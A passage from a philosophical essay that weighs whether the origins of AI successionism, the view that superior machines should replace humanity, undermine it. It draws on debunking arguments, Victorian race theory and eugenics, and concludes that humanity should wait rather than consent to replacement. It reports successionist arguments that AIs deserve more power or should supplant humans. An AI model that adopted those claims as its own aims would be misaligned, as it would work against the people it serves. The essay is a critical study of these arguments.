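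Successionists may have good arguments, but people have more reason to examine where their convictions came from than to examine the origins of statistics or contraception. Statistical methods can be proved and contraception can rest on the consent of the person who uses it, while successionists have no proof and humanity has not agreed to be replaced.

### When origins matter

Boudry thinks the origin of a belief is irrelevant only if there is very strong independent evidence for it. His example is the Ouija board, on which people rest their fingers on a glass that moves from letter to letter and seems to spell out messages from the dead. Psychologists found that people push the glass themselves, with tiny movements they don't notice. This doesn't prove there are no spirits, but the glass would move whether or not there were any, so its movement is no evidence for them.

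The same reasoning applies to intuitions, meaning judgements that seem true to us without an argument. How much an intuition should change our minds depends on how much likelier we would be to have it if it were true:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of having the intuition if it is true ÷ chance of having it if it is false)

Suppose you initially think a claim has a one in five chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. If 90 per cent of people would find it obvious when true, and only 10 per cent when false, then finding it obvious raises the odds to 9 to 4, or a chance of about 69 per cent. If 90 per cent would find it obvious either way, the chance stays at one in five. Learning that an intuition has an unreliable origin therefore removes the support it gave the claim, but does not make the claim false.

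In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street applies a similar argument to values in general, claiming that natural selection has greatly influenced what we value. Parents who cared for their young left more descendants than those who didn't, and people almost everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel called upon to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

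Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, even after reflection. A realist has to explain how evolution is related to these truths. If there is no relation, we could have arrived at the truth only by luck, like a sailor who hopes to reach Bermuda by letting the wind and tides carry the boat. Thinking harder would not help much, because we can only test some of our values against others, which evolution also influenced.

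Alternatively, the realist can say that evolution favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. Street thinks this is poor science. Parents who care for their children leave more descendants whether or not such care is good, so biologists can explain why people tend to do it without supposing that anyone perceived a moral truth. She concludes that realism is mistaken and that what is valuable ultimately depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

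Successionists could use her argument against their opponents. Evolution would probably have made us prefer our own kind even if humans were no more important than machines, so the strength of Nina Panickssery's preference for her own kind is poor evidence that humans are more important. But the argument doesn't count against people who, like Bernard Williams, claim only that humans are more important to us.

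Successionists who say that a world of machines would be better from the point of view of the universe are more exposed to Street's argument, because their conviction that joy is good and suffering bad also has an evolutionary history. They could drop that claim and say only that they care more about flourishing minds than about human ones. Street's argument would then not count against their preference, but other people would have no obvious reason to share it.

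### Doubts about debunking

Srinivasan is more sceptical of such arguments. She thinks the most promising version says that a belief isn't knowledge if the method that produced it could easily have produced a false one. But it is hard to describe the method fairly. She imagines a critic who says that her feminism is merely the result of left-wing indoctrination. She would reply that her method is to reflect on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory. Neither description is neutral, because each assumes part of what they disagree about.

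A critic could likewise say that Derek Shiller favours replacement because he has absorbed a habit of ranking lives. Shiller could reply that he reasoned from cases such as global warming, and a reader would have to assess that reasoning to know who was right.

The critics' own belief in human equality also has a history. Many of them would probably have believed in superior races if they had grown up in Pearson's circle. Srinivasan thinks we can keep such convictions but have to accept that we were lucky to acquire them. She warns that people have often justified dominating others on the grounds that they themselves were the lucky ones.

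Queloz (2021) argues in *The Practical Origins of Ideas* that the genetic fallacy lies in drawing conclusions from irrelevant facts about an idea's origins. Origins can be relevant, for example, when an idea derives its authority from its history. A religious ritual whose authority rests on the belief that a prophet founded it loses that authority if historians find that a king invented it for political reasons.

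Some successionists make a claim about their idea's ancestry when they present concern for machines as the next step after the campaigns against slavery and racism. That claim would fail if historians showed that these successionists had learned to think this way from people who ranked races, but their other arguments would be unaffected.

Queloz also warns against what the philosopher Nicholas Smyth calls continuity failure. An idea can outlive the conditions that gave it its original purpose, so it may no longer serve that purpose. The "dying race" doctrine suited settlers who wanted land. Even if successionism descended from it, critics would still have to show whom successionism serves today.

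Critics who cite successionism's origins against it would also have to say what those origins give people a reason to do. A suspicious origin might be a reason to disbelieve successionists, to check their reasoning more carefully, or just to keep them away from decisions about other people's children. The last two don't require successionism to be false. *How far can genealogies affect the space of reasons?* (2024) finds a similar ambiguity in arguments that use an idea's origins to defend it.

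### The argument from habit

A better version of the critics' argument concerns why successionism appeals to people:

1. Successionism appeals to people largely because it seems obvious to them that superior beings should take the place of inferior ones.
2. This seems obvious because of a habit of ranking lives and expecting the lower to make way.
3. The habit has made similar conclusions seem obvious when they were false, as when Victorians thought that Aboriginal Tasmanians were giving way to their betters.
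4. So the fact that succession seems right is little evidence that it is.
5. Successionists have no other strong reason for it.
6. So people should not accept successionism at present.

This argument doesn't depend on who read whom, because people can share a habit of thought without learning it from one another. Its weakness is that critics have not yet supplied the evidence its first and fifth premises need.

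Successionism may appeal to people for other reasons. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the belief comforts people who fear what they are building. This is also an argument from origins, but it doesn't involve ranking lives. Other successionists rely on forecasts. Finding out whether Moravec is right that robots will outcompete us requires studying economics and robotics, not his intuitions.

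To establish the fifth premise, critics have to answer successionists' arguments one at a time. Shiller's argument, for example, assumes that artificial beings could be conscious and that we owe future generations the best possible lives. A critic who shows that either assumption is wrong has a good objection and hardly needs the argument from habit.

Critics also have to describe the habit at the right level of generality. "Comparing lives" is too broad, because doing so is often reliable. Doctors, for example, are right to think that a life without migraines usually goes better than the same life with them. Most successionists don't rank human races, so that description is too narrow. The most useful description is probably concluding that one kind of being should give up its place because another kind is superior. This fits Pearson, Wells in 1901, and Sutton when he asks why smarter AIs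 shouldn't have more power. It fits Shiller less well, since he compares how good lives would be for those who live them, but he too concludes that one kind should make way for another.

### The track record

Critics can also appeal to experience, which doesn't require them to explain why anyone believes in succession. People who were certain that history favoured a superior kind have repeatedly been wrong. Wallace was wrong about the Māori, Wells came to doubt his own breeding proposals within two years, and Carl Brigham disowned his ranking of European peoples. The Nazis, who believed Germans were a superior race, planned to clear much of eastern Europe for German settlers and murdered millions of people before losing the war. All of them could have said that the science of their day supported them.

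This record is a good reason to distrust such confidence, even when it feels scientific. It is weaker evidence about machines, because the earlier errors were mostly about differences between groups of humans, which were small or non-existent, whereas machines already far exceed us at some tasks. People who predicted that computers would beat the world chess champion were right, though some expected it decades too early. Critics also risk picking only the cases that went badly.

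Successionists can cite history too. People who were certain that only their own kind mattered have defended slavery and treated animals with great cruelty. Anyone who learns caution from the history of eugenics should learn it from this as well. But the two lessons are compatible, since people can refuse to let machines replace humanity and also avoid mistreating machines that might be conscious.

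Suppose the successionists are right and a civilisation of happy machines would last ten million years. Waiting a century to be surer would lose one part in 100,000 of that time, whereas replacing humanity if they are wrong could lose everything of value for good. Waiting is therefore better while there is still something to learn, unless the delay would destroy the opportunity, for example through a war. If researchers eventually found a reliable test for consciousness and the machines passed it, the mistakes of Victorian race theorists would be a poor reason to doubt the result.
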